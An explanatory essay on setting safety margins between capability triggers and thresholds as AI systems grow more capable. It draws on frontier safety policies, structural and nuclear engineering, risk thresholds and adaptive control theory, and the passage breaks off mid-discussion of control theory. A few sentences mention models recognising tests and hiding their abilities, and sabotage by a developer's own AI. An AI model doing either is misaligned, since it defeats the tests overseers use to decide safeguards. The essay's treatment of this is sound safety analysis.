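# How wide safety margins should be as an AI system becomes more capable during training

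## What is a safety margin for an AI system whose abilities are still growing?

A safety margin, or buffer, is the distance between the point at which people act and the point at which they expect harm to begin. For example, if engineers calculate that a road bridge would fail under 100 tonnes, they may post a limit of 40 tonnes. The margin is then 60 tonnes, and the factor of safety, which is the ratio of the two loads, is 2.5. Engineers leave that much room because they cannot test most bridges to destruction, steel corrodes, and an overloaded lorry will eventually cross. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) describes this as the traditional way of building in safety, in which engineers work out the maximum load and then apply a factor or a margin to it.

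The method works well when the load and the strength of the structure are fairly stable. A sound bridge does not become much weaker from one year to the next, and when lorries get heavier the highway authority usually has time to respond. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system under development, both keep changing. The load is what the system can do and what people ask of it, since its abilities are what could cause harm. The structure is the set of safeguards that has to hold: the security around the system, the monitoring of its use, and the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The abilities grow month by month, while developers strengthen the safeguards and attackers find ways round them. A limit that was right in spring could therefore be too loose or too strict by summer.

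A safety margin might need to widen, narrow or stay the same as an AI system becomes more capable, both during a single training run and from one model to the next. Deciding which requires defining a few terms.

### Margin, trigger and threshold on one scale

Suppose a developer scores a model's skill at breaking into computer networks from 0 to 100, and judges that a model at 80 could do serious harm without stronger safeguards. Eighty is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator calls for stronger safeguards. To act before a model reaches 80, the developer sets its trigger, the test result that starts the response, at 60. The safety margin is the 20 points between the trigger and the threshold.

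The 20-point margin has to cover growth between tests, measurement error, and growth while safeguards are put in place. Suppose a model scores 55 in one round of tests and 70 in the next. Half the margin has gone before anybody knows that the model has passed the trigger. Suppose the testers also missed something and the true score is 74. Putting the safeguards in place takes six more weeks, during which training continues and the model gains another five points, reaching 79. If any of these had gone slightly worse, the model would have passed 80 before the safeguards were ready, which is called overshoot.

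Growth between tests, delay and measurement error each use up part of the margin, and the size of the possible harm affects how much a prudent developer would want left over. As models improve, growth between tests may speed up while measurement gets better, or the reverse, and a single verdict of "wider" or "narrower" can hide these opposing changes.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, explained why it is hard to avoid training a model past a capability threshold before testing for it. Developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a model in the middle of training takes effort, and serious tests may take a long time because they probably require some extra training. Anthropic therefore designed its tests to trigger slightly below the capability levels that concerned it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*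 (2024) explains that work may proceed if a model is below a capability threshold, or if it is above the threshold and adequate safety measures are in place.

The 80 is the least reliable number on the scale because nobody has measured the point at which harm begins. The developer estimated it by thinking through what an attacker would need. The structural engineer A. N. Beal, writing about building codes, compared reducing safety factors to tiptoeing towards the edge of an overgrown cliff, where the first steps are safe but nobody knows which later step won't be. Beal added that the mistake might stay hidden for years, until the buildings met their full design loads, and that many thousands of them might have been built by then.

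### How a model gains ability

A model begins as a very large set of numbers that produces nonsense. Training adjusts the numbers until the model predicts text or other data well, and its abilities grow as the developer uses more calculation, known as compute. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and can test them. But a half-trained checkpoint is awkward to test. Anthropic warned in 2023 that such a checkpoint might lack abilities that later stages of training would bring out, and that performance might not rise in proportion to compute in the middle of a run.

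An AI system's abilities keep growing after the main training run ends. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, adapts the model to particular tasks. Developers and customers give it tools, such as a web browser, and scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan, act, check the result and try again. They can also let it compute for longer before it answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from such techniques, though larger training runs still help.

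A model can cross a threshold without being retrained if someone writes better software around it. Anthropic's first policy allowed for this in two ways. The company committed to testing every three months for gains from fine-tuning and tools, in addition to testing as compute increased. It also judged a model by the abilities that further work costing less than 1 per cent of the training budget could bring out, partly because anyone who stole the model could do that work too.

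The next generation begins when the developer starts a new training run with more compute and better methods. The boundary between generations is partly a matter of convention. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts checkpoints and versions as one model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. It still requires a new assessment if a version has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier case for accepting its risks. So "the same model" can become more capable after its first assessment, and a margin that was adequate at release may shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it.

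To put these kinds of growth on one scale, developers use effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic defined it in 2023 as roughly the compute a model would have taken to train if nobody had improved the techniques. In practice, the company tracked measures such as the model's error in predicting text held back from training. The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient make a ninefold "effective scaleup". Because the factors multiply, distances on this scale are ratios, so Anthropic expressed its first buffer as a sixfold increase in effective compute, whereas the imaginary developer above had a buffer of 20 points.

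Effective compute is a rough scale for setting safety margins. Bengio and colleagues describe present abilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems manage some very hard tasks but fail at simpler ones. Two models with the same effective compute may therefore differ in how close they are to danger, and one model may be close to a threshold in biology but far from one in computer security.

Even a well-chosen scale is useless unless testers can measure accurately where the model stands on it. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists methods that include more computing time during the test, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and careful wording of the instructions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares companies' policies, describes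 the aim as avoiding underestimates of the model's full capabilities. If testers do too little elicitation, the model looks weaker than it is, a problem called under-elicitation. Safety training can have the same effect, since a model that refuses to help with a dangerous task may score no better than one that cannot do it. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

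A test score is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it cannot. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could yet establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. When testers fail to elicit an ability that a model has, the remaining safety margin looks wider than it is.

### Where a margin can sit

The margin lies below a capability threshold on the 0-to-100 scale. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind, for example, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets "alert thresholds" slightly below them, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. A developer worried about cyberattacks might start responding once a model can find flaws in practice targets, well before it can break into a defended network unaided.

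A safety margin can also come from limiting what a system may do. For example, the owner of a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, may believe it could safely change the live version of a product but still confine it to a test copy until an employee has reviewed its work. Permissions then set the margin between what the agent may do and what would be dangerous. In other cases, limits on money, speed or distance from a wall might set it. Anthropic's 2026 policy lists internal compartmentalisation, restrictions and code review among the safeguards a developer would probably need as sabotage by its own AI systems became harder to rule out.

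People can also build the margin into an estimate of risk, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Aviation regulators do this when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, an example cited in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum. An AI developer might decide to tolerate a one in 10,000 chance per year of some disaster, but release a model only if its estimate was below one in 100,000, which leaves a tenfold margin. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends leaving this kind of room for uncertainty in both the risk estimate and the safeguards.

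The risk from an AI system is hard to estimate. Aviation has long records and well-understood ways of failing, but the Forum points out that AI lacks such historical data and may fail in unprecedented ways. Most companies base their policies on capabilities instead, because these are easier to measure. But a capability threshold leaves out much that a risk estimate would include, such as who will use the system and for what.

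A developer could reasonably narrow one of these margins while widening another. After a year of good monitoring, it might let the coding agent do more, and in the same month lower the trigger on its biology tests because models were improving faster. Anyone who proposes a narrower margin has to say which margin they mean.

### Shrink, grow or stay fixed

The argument for shrinking the margin is that much of it covers what people don't yet know about how a system behaves, and they learn more as they test and use it. For example, engineers who assess an old bridge can measure its actual cracks and settlement, which removes some of the uncertainty its designers faced.

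The argument for widening the margin is that a more capable system can do more damage when it fails and may gain more ability before anyone tests it again. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that higher levels of risk might warrant more frequent tests and a more conservative buffer, to account for how quickly fine-tuning and elicitation were improving. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a rule in which the required buffers depend on a model's effective compute multiplied by scores for its autonomy and its reach. Under that rule, a company that connected an unchanged model to many more systems would face a new assessment because the model's reach had grown. A very capable model in a sealed test environment would still get a reach score above zero.

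The argument for keeping the margin fixed is that a limit agreed on in advance covers dangers that nobody can estimate and is harder to relax when a launch is close. Doorn and Hansson make the first point about engineering in general, arguing that safety factors are indispensable against dangers that cannot be assigned a meaningful probability. The Frontier Model Forum makes a point similar to the second, warning that decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc if developers have not defined their thresholds beforehand.

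A fixed margin has to be fixed in some unit, though, such as effective compute or time. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a model would take about ten months to cross a sixfold buffer in effective compute. If progress doubled in speed, to 81-fold a year, it would take about five. The margin would be the same in effective compute but half as long in time, and a developer who needs six months to prepare its safeguards would no longer have enough time.

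## How is the width of a margin calculated?

Structural engineers have two main ways of setting the margin between a structure's strength and the load it must carry. They can apply a fixed safety factor, for example by making a beam twice as strong as the expected load requires. Or they can estimate the chance that the beam will fail and strengthen it until that chance is below a target. Similarly, an AI developer choosing a trigger can pick a round number and keep to it, or calculate a margin from estimates of how fast its models improve and how wrong its tests may be.

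### Safety factors and probabilistic design

According to Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006), numerical safety factors probably date from the second half of the nineteenth century. In the 1860s, for instance, a German railway engineer recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. In the standard accounts that Hansson summarises, the factor compensates for higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error.

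Engineers can often describe variations in loads and materials statistically. Hansson argues that the other sources of failure are harder to treat this way, because it is hard to see how anyone could accurately adjust a calculation for the possibility that it is wrong. A safety factor gives some protection against such mistakes without requiring anyone to estimate how likely they are. Engineers can be precise only about the things they know how to calculate. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) points out that the result can look strange, because they calculate loads and stresses to a precision of 0.01 per cent and then add a margin of 50 to 100 per cent.

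However, a single factor doesn't show how much safety it provides. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) compares safety factors to the rule that drivers should stay three seconds behind the car in front. The rule balances speed against safety and accounts for reaction times and brakes, but drivers can follow it without calculating anything. The paper also shows how a factor can be less cautious than it looks. Toxicologists often divide a dose that caused no observed harm in animals by 10 to allow for differences between animals and people. In an invented example, the harmless dose for rats is 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the rule gives 0.4 for humans. A statistical analysis of the same data suggests that the highest harmless dose for humans could be as low as about 0.15.

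In probabilistic design, engineers give each uncertain quantity a range of possible values and calculate the chance that the load will exceed the strength. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) reports that the European building code has a standard target of about 8 failures in 100,000 over a working life of 50 years. The target is stricter where a failure would do more damage. Engineers can also work backwards from a target to a safety factor, so many factors in modern codes are simplified probability calculations.

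This method deals well with errors that engineers have thought to include. Vrouwenvelder considers completely unforeseen hazards very rare and worries more about those that people forget, neglect or underestimate. Engineers guard against these by designing structures in which local damage, whatever its cause, does not lead to total collapse. Deliberate attacks are also extremely difficult to model, because an attacker looks for a load greater than the structure's strength. This is a serious limitation of the method for AI, where many of the feared harms involve someone trying to get round the safeguards.

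Supporters of probabilistic design reply that a lack of data is a problem for both methods. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of engineers, makes this argument in its model code. The committee treats probabilities as degrees of belief, or best estimates that will sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. This is a good answer to the complaint about scarce data, but it doesn't help with a source of error that nobody included in the calculation.

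Hansson imagines a risk analysis showing that a ship is almost certain not to sink and that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer would include the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis might be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. Doorn and Hansson conclude that probability calculations and safety factors complement each other, since the calculations help engineers set priorities and compare safety measures, while safety factors cover what the calculations may miss. An AI developer could likewise calculate as much of the margin as it can and then add a reserve for what it may have missed.

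### A formula for the part that can be calculated

The following formula is only an illustration, built from the parts of the margin described earlier:

m = g(T + R) + e + zσ

Here m is the margin, in points on the developer's 0-to-100 scale. The model gains g points a month, the developer tests it every T months, and new safeguards take R months to put in place. The letter e stands for points gained after the test, for example when someone gives the model better tools. The measurement error has a standard deviation of σ, which is roughly how far test scores typically fall from the true score. The developer allows for z standard deviations of this error, and z rises with the confidence the developer demands.

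The formula is based on the worst timing, in which a model scores just below the trigger and training continues. The next test, T months later, shows that the model has passed the trigger, and putting the safeguards in place takes another R months. By then the model has gained g(T + R) points from training and e points from better tools. Its true score may also have been higher than its measured score from the start. The model overshoots the capability threshold if this measurement error is larger than the margin left after those gains. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), setting z at 2.33 leaves a 1 per cent chance of overshooting.

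Suppose the model gains 1 point a month, tests take place every three months, and safeguards take one month to put in place. Later improvements add 1 point, and the error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The margin is then 1 × (3 + 1) + 1 + 2.33 × 1, or 7.33 points. With a capability threshold of 80, the trigger would be at about 72.7.

The table shows what happens to the margin when one input changes and the others stay the same.

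| Input | Growth | Later gains | Error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 1 | 2.33 | 7.33 |
| Half the measurement error | 4 | 1 | 1.17 | 6.17 |
| Twice the growth rate | 8 | 1 | 2.33 | 11.33 |
| A 0.1 per cent chance of overshoot (z = 3.09) | 4 | 1 | 3.09 | 8.09 |
| Tests every month | 2 | 1 | 2.33 | 5.33 |

In this example, the rate of improvement affects the margin more than measurement error does. If models start improving twice as fast, the developer needs 4 more points of margin, while perfect tests would save only 2.33. The developer could keep its original margin despite the faster improvement by testing every month instead of every three months. But more frequent testing can reduce the margin only so far, because the model keeps improving while the developer puts safeguards in place. Even with continuous testing, the original example would need a margin of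 4.33 points.

The same method works for a buffer measured in effective compute, such as Anthropic's sixfold one, if the developer multiplies the ratios, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

### Estimating growth and delay

The growth rate has to describe the coming months, but the developer can only measure past growth. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes measuring a company's rate of improvement by dividing the difference in capability between two of its models by the time between them, which must be at least three months. The proposal uses this rate to detect when progress has become five times as fast as a baseline. At five times the growth rate in the example, the margin would have to be 23.33 points. If progress is still speeding up, an average over the past three months will underestimate growth over the next four.

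Nuclear engineers have had a similar problem with instruments whose readings drift, so they choose how often to recalibrate an instrument partly by estimating how fast it drifts. *Regulatory Positions on Safety Related Setpoints and Instrumentation* (2000) describes how an inspector found in August 1999 that half of twelve instruments in a reactor's shutdown system had drifted outside their specification after only two years. The planned calibration intervals were therefore no longer valid. A schedule of AI tests would fail in the same way if models improved faster than expected.

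A developer can respond to faster growth by testing more often or by lowering the trigger. Google DeepMind's framework mentions both options in case rapid progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 10 per cent for how often it tests, partly because the framework does not explain what the buffer is or what determines how often to test.

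The delay term also depends on what the developer does after the trigger. If it stops training on the day of the test result, the model gains no capability while the developer puts the safeguards in place, and the margin in the example falls to 6.33. However, in the mathematical model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a pause must begin before the monthly hazard passes a ceiling, last long enough for safety research to keep the hazard below the ceiling once development resumes, and end before the developer loses its lead. The necessary length depends on the logarithm of the excess hazard. Other things being equal, a hazard that would reach 100 times the ceiling requires a pause twice as long as one that would reach 10 times the ceiling. A developer with a short lead may therefore be unable to meet all three conditions.

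### Errors that run in one direction

Nuclear engineering again shows why the formula adds e separately instead of treating later gains as one more source of random error. Nuclear engineers choose a setpoint, the instrument reading at which a protective system starts to act. According to ISA (2000), a professional society for instrumentation engineers, they choose it so that the system can stop a dangerous change in the reactor before it exceeds a safety limit. The setpoint corresponds to the trigger, and the safety limit to the capability threshold.

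When several errors are random and independent, engineers often square them, add the squares and take the square root. This gives a smaller total than simple addition because random errors partly cancel out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 89-68* warned licensees that this method produces too small a margin when an error is known to change in only one direction, and that the instrument may then act too late.

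Gains after a test are this kind of error, because better tools usually make a model more capable. If the developer in the example combined e with the measurement error as though both were random, their total would be 2.54 points instead of 3.33. The margin would shrink to 6.54 points, and the chance of overshoot would be about 6 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Under-elicitation also makes scores too low, never too high. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models this mathematically by treating a test result as a lower bound on how dangerous a system is. In one example, the danger grows by one unit each time step. A more sensitive test detects that the system has crossed a given level after 0.5 steps on average, and a less sensitive one after 1.5. If each step were a month, a developer using the less sensitive test would need one more point of margin in the example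 above. The underestimate also grew over time in the model, even though the tests got no worse. A developer that knows its tests tend to give low scores should therefore add the usual shortfall to its margin, as well as allowing for random error.

### Why the shape of the error matters

The example used a normal distribution, in which large errors are extremely rare. The developer can therefore cut the chance of overshoot from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent by raising z from 2.33 to 3.09, which increases the error term by only about a third.

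Large errors might be much more common than that. If they follow a power law with an exponent of 2, an error twice as large is only four times as rare. The developer would then have to multiply the error term by the square root of 10, or about 3.16, to make overshoot ten times less likely.

If the normal distribution and the power law both give an error term of 2.33 points at a 1 per cent chance, the developer needs a margin of 7.33 points in either case. At 0.1 per cent, it needs 8.09 points under the normal distribution and 12.37 under the power law. At 0.01 per cent, the figures are 8.72 and 28.3. This power law has no finite standard deviation, so a σ calculated from past errors would be misleading.

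A developer would find it hard to tell which distribution applied. Hansson describes the same difficulty with building materials, where engineers often have too little data to choose between two distributions that look similar in the middle but differ greatly at the extremes. Hansson gives this as a major reason engineers often use safety factors even for risks that they would, in theory, prefer to treat with probabilities. A developer that had compared measured and true abilities in 50 models would have less than an even chance of having seen a 1-in-100 error, and would have almost no evidence about 1-in-1,000 errors.

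Some very large errors in AI tests are plausible. For example, the testers might miss a technique that unlocks a whole set of abilities, or a model that recognised the test might hide what it could do. A developer that takes these possibilities seriously can't gain much confidence by adding another standard deviation to the margin. It would do better to look for the causes of large errors or to limit what the model may do.

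### What chance of overshoot is acceptable?

The 1 per cent in the example was arbitrary. To choose more carefully, a developer can compare the consequences of acting too early and too late. Acting too early delays a useful product and spends money on safeguards that the model doesn't need yet, but people may be harmed if the developer acts too late.

Suppose the developer is deciding whether to widen its margin by a small amount. Let p be the chance of overshoot, E the loss from acting too early by that amount, and L the loss from acting too late by the same amount. The extra width prevents a loss of L with probability p and causes a loss of E with probability 1 − p. Widening is worthwhile as long as pL is greater than (1 − p)E, so the best margin is the one at which p = E/(E + L). The acceptable chance of overshoot is 1 per cent if L is 99 times E, and 0.1 per cent if L is 999 times E.

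When the harm becomes about ten times worse, the margin in the example grows from 7.33 points to 8.09 if errors follow the normal distribution, but to 12.37 if they follow the power law. So the argument that more capable models need much wider margins because they can do more damage depends partly on how common large errors are.

Structural engineers make a similar comparison when they look for the design with the lowest total cost, which Vrouwenvelder expresses as the cost of building plus the cost of failure multiplied by its probability. JCSS's *Target Reliability* lists the resulting yearly failure rates in a table. The accepted rate is about 1 in 1,000 where a failure would have minor consequences and safety is expensive, about 1 in a million where the consequences would be large and safety is cheap, and about 1 in 100,000 for the most common kind of building. If the consequences would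 be extreme, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and adds that the conclusion might be not to build.

JCSS also recommends accepting a higher failure rate when loads or strengths are very uncertain, as in earthquakes, because high reliability would then cost too much. In the AI example, doubling the measurement error would widen the margin to 9.66 points. A developer that followed this advice might accept a 5 per cent chance of overshoot, which would reduce the margin to 8.29 points. The narrower margin would be hard to defend if most of the harm fell on people who had no say in the decision, since the developer would be saving its own money by exposing them to more risk.

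The buffer rule in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* accounts for the size of the harm more directly, through its scores for autonomy and reach. But the autonomy score is relative to the most autonomous system in the industry so far. When a competitor releases a more autonomous system, an older model's score falls even though the model is no less dangerous.

A developer also needs to specify the period or number of occasions that an acceptable chance of overshoot covers. If it accepted a 1 per cent chance at each threshold and approached ten thresholds in a year, the chance of at least one overshoot would be nearly 10 per cent, assuming the errors were independent. Even established industries have not settled on an acceptable level of risk. *Risk-Informed Approaches to Safety Regulation*, a volume from the US National Academies, says that writers of building codes typically choose the targets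 for high-consequence events "somewhat arbitrarily" and by judgement.

### Using risk to set the capability threshold

So far the capability threshold of 80 has been taken as given. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how a developer could derive it from a risk threshold, which is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a model's abilities to the harm. For a biological attack, the steps might include a terrorist group having the idea, developing the weapon and releasing it. Finally, it works out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit, and sets the capability threshold at that level.

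One advantage of a common limit, such as a number of expected deaths, is that a company can use it to compare its thresholds for biology and computer security. If it sets them separately, it may accept far more risk in one area than in the other without realising. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also think that companies concentrate on whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and pay too little attention to how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds too strict.

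They also recommend a larger "margin of safety" for more serious and less reversible harms, and cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where the accepted yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people is 1 in 100,000. For 100 deaths it is 1 in 10 million, so an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the accepted yearly chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country.

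The main weakness of the approach is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, partly because historical data is lacking. People also have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about potential attackers, so neither has all the information needed. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to inform their choice of capability thresholds but not determine it, and that they rely mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions.

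Researchers have since tried to improve the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step method that breaks each path to harm into measurable parts and assigns a number to each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks, using estimates from human experts and language models that simulate them. It acknowledges significant uncertainty but argues that specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little research on measures of risk for the most advanced AI and warns against settling too early on simple scores, because one risk may involve many scenarios that affect each other.

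An error in the risk estimate can easily be larger than the whole margin. Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of some disaster. It estimates that a model scoring 80 would pose that risk, and that the risk doubles with every 5 points. If the true risk is ten times as high at every score, a model reaches the accepted risk at about 63, more than 9 points below the trigger of 72.7, so the developer would act too late even if it measured its models perfectly. To guard against this, it would need to add a separate reserve to the 7.33 points, but the formula doesn't determine how large that reserve should be.

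## Does adaptive control show that margins can shrink as a system learns?

Control engineers have proved that, under certain assumptions, a controller can reduce its safety margin as it learns about the machine it is running, without ever breaking a safety limit. A controller is a device that regulates a machine such as an aircraft, furnace or robot.

Adaptive control probably provides the most rigorous argument for shrinking margins in any field. But the argument assumes that the machine stays the same, or changes only slowly, while the controller learns about it, whereas training is meant to change an AI system.

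### How a controller learns while it runs a machine

A controller measures what a machine is doing and adjusts it, as a thermostat does with a heater. In adaptive control, the controller also uses those measurements to update its model of the machine. For example, as an aircraft burns fuel, its autopilot might revise its estimate of how strongly the aircraft responds to its control surfaces.

Model predictive control chooses each adjustment by looking ahead. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (Lu, Cannon and Koksal-Rivet, 2020) describes how the controller uses a model to find the best series of adjustments over a limited period, subject to limits on what the machine may do. It makes only the first adjustment, then takes a new measurement and plans again.

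No model is exactly right, so a plan that only just stays within the limits according to the model may break them in practice. Engineers therefore use constraint tightening, in which the controller plans within limits stricter than the real ones. The gap between the two is the safety margin, and it has to cover the worst combination of model error and outside disturbance. Zhang and Shi (2019), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for A Class of Constrained Linear Systems*, point out that a controller with a fixed allowance for uncertainty is relatively conservative when the uncertain quantity is constant or changes slowly. It still allows for values that its measurements could rule out.

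In set-membership identification, the controller starts with every value that an unknown quantity, or parameter, could have. After each measurement, it discards any value that could not have produced that result under any disturbance within the assumed bound. It then plans again, tightening the constraints only as much as the remaining values require.

### A worked example

Suppose a trolley starts each run 10 metres from a wall. A command of u moves it θu metres, where θ is a fixed number that depends on the motor and wheels. Bumps in the floor can add or subtract up to 0.2 metres. At first, the engineers know only that θ lies between 0.5 and 1.5.

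The largest safe command is 9.8/1.5, or 6.53, which would just bring the trolley to the wall if θ were 1.5 and the bumps added 0.2 metres. The controller's best estimate of θ is 1.0, the middle of the range, so the trolley's expected stopping point is 3.47 metres short of the wall, and this distance is the margin.

On the first run, the controller gives a cautious command of 2, and the trolley moves 1.7 metres. Without the bumps, it would have moved between 1.5 and 1.9 metres, so θ must lie between 0.75 and 0.95. On the second run, a command of 4 moves the trolley 3.3 metres, which puts θ between 0.775 and 0.875.

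| Stage | Possible values of θ | Largest safe command | Margin in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | 0.5 to 1.5 | 6.53 | 3.47 |
| After the first run | 0.75 to 0.95 | 10.32 | 1.23 |
| After the second run | 0.775 to 0.875 | 11.20 | 0.76 |
| With exact knowledge of θ | 0.8 | 12.25 | 0.20 |

Two short runs have cut the margin by 78 per cent without any risk of hitting the wall. More runs could reduce it further, but never below 0.2 metres, because that much is needed to allow for the uneven floor, however well the trolley is understood.

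The controller learns more from some commands than from others. If the first command had been 0.25 and the trolley had moved 0.2 metres, that result would have been consistent with any θ from 0 to 1.6, so the controller could not have ruled out any of the values it was considering.

### What the proof guarantees

Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019), in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, proved a result of this kind for machines with several unknown parameters. Their controller plans a path with a "tube" around it, wide enough to contain every path the machine could take given the remaining parameter values and the possible disturbances. The whole tube has to stay within the limits. In simplified form, the size of the tube changes from one planned step to the next as follows:

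s′ = (ρ + ηL)s + d + ηD

Here s is the tube's current size and s′ is its size at the next step. The number ρ is below 1 and reflects how strongly the controller pulls the machine back towards the planned path. The term d is the largest effect of a disturbance, and η is the width of the range of parameter values that are still possible. L and D translate that uncertainty into movement of the machine. Learning reduces η, which narrows the tube, but does not change d, which corresponds to the bumps in the floor.

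Köhler and colleagues give values for these constants in a simulation of a mass on a spring. According to the formula, the tube around the mass would settle at about 0.95 with the initial uncertainty, and at no more than about 0.27 if the controller had the exact parameters. So learning could remove most of the margin in that case, though it would remove less if the disturbances were stronger or the initial knowledge were better.

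The theorem guarantees that if the controller can find a safe plan at the start, it can find one at every later step, and the machine always stays within its limits. The main step in the proof is to show that each new tube fits inside the old one. The new tube fits because the controller discards only impossible parameter values, so a path safe for the larger range is also safe for the smaller one.

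To keep the proof valid, Köhler and colleagues have to give up some of the possible narrowing. They use the same width of uncertainty for every parameter, so the least certain parameter sets the width for all of them. A controller that had measured a spring's stiffness almost perfectly, but not its damping, would still need a wide tube.

The guarantee also requires that the machine follows a linear equation whose form the engineers know, that the true parameters lie within the initial range and stay fixed, and that no disturbance exceeds the assumed bound.

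If the bound is wrong, the trolley can hit the wall. Suppose θ is really 0.8 and the bumps can subtract 0.5 metres, but the engineers assumed a maximum of 0.2. A command of 2 might then move the trolley only 1.1 metres. The controller would calculate that θ was at most 0.65 and allow a command of 15.08, which would carry the trolley about 12 metres if the wall weren't there. With the original margin, it would have stopped after about 5 metres.

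A second short run could have revealed the mistake. If a command of 4 moved the trolley 3.2 metres, θ would have to be at least 0.75, which contradicts the earlier result. Engineers can treat such a contradiction as a sign that one of their assumptions is false. But this helps only if the controller makes the second run before it uses the narrower margin.

Köhler and colleagues also extend their method to parameters that change slowly, provided the engineers know the maximum change per step. The controller then has to widen the range again as its measurements get older. If θ could rise or fall by 0.02 per run, five runs without a useful measurement would widen the range from 0.775–0.875 to 0.675–0.975, and the margin would grow from 0.76 to 1.71 metres.

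A controller needs informative measurements to narrow its margin but not to stay safe, since one that learns nothing keeps its wide margin. Lu and colleagues prove that the range of possible parameters shrinks towards the true values, with probability 1, if the inputs are "persistently exciting", meaning varied enough to reveal every parameter. The engineers also need a tight bound on the disturbances. If they assume larger bumps than the floor has, the trolley remains safe, but the controller may never narrow θ down to a single value.

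### What learning achieved in simulations

Köhler and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated mass attached to a spring and a damper. The controller had to move the mass back and forth between positions 0 and 1 while keeping it between −0.1 and 1.1 despite disturbances. It started with a range of possible values for the spring constant, 0.5 to 1.5, and for the damping constant, 0.1 to 0.3. The true values, 0.5 and 0.3, were at the edges of those ranges.

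The adaptive controller followed the target much more closely than a similar controller that did not learn, and computing time rose by only about 2 per cent. But the adaptive controller also used a better estimate of the parameters to choose its path, so the narrower margin was not the only reason for the improvement. The simulated machine also satisfied all the theorem's assumptions, which a real one might not.

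*Active exploration in adaptive model predictive control* (Parsi, Iannelli and Smith, 2020) shows how much an adaptive controller can gain from inputs that help it learn. The simulated system had two inputs, and the effect of one was very uncertain. An ordinary adaptive controller made little use of that input, so it learned little about it. Its total penalty for distance from the target and control effort was 6.04. Two other controllers chose commands partly for the information they would provide, and used the uncertain input more. Their penalties were 4.49 and 4.21, which are 25 and 30 per cent lower.

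The extra exploration was safe because the controllers still planned for every parameter value they had not ruled out. The main drawback was computing time, which rose from about 0.04 seconds per calculation to 0.9 seconds or more. Control theorists have studied the trade-off between learning and immediate performance for more than six decades (Parsi, Liu and colleagues, 2022, *Dual adaptive MPC using an exact set-membership reformulation*).

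A controller can also improve without a narrower margin. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli, 2025) compares Köhler and colleagues' method with a new one that also reuses predictions from earlier attempts at the same task. After 20 attempts, the older method had an objective value of 159 (lower is better). The new one had a value of 139 in its best version and 161 in the version with the shortest planning horizon. The best possible value with the exact parameters was 135. Both methods narrowed the range of parameters in the same way, so the gain came from better planning. Improved performance therefore doesn't prove that the margin was the obstacle.

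### When optimal and adaptive controllers fail

Two well-known results in control theory show how a controller can perform well and still be close to failure. They concern the stability margin, which is how far a real machine can differ from the engineers' model before the controller makes it unstable. This margin protects against errors in what people believe about a system, as does a distance from a wall or a capability threshold, though it is a different kind of margin.

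By the 1970s, engineers could calculate the optimal controller for a linear machine with random noise. They also knew that if the controller could measure the machine's state exactly, the machine would remain stable even if the controller's commands had only half their intended effect. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no such guarantee holds when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements.

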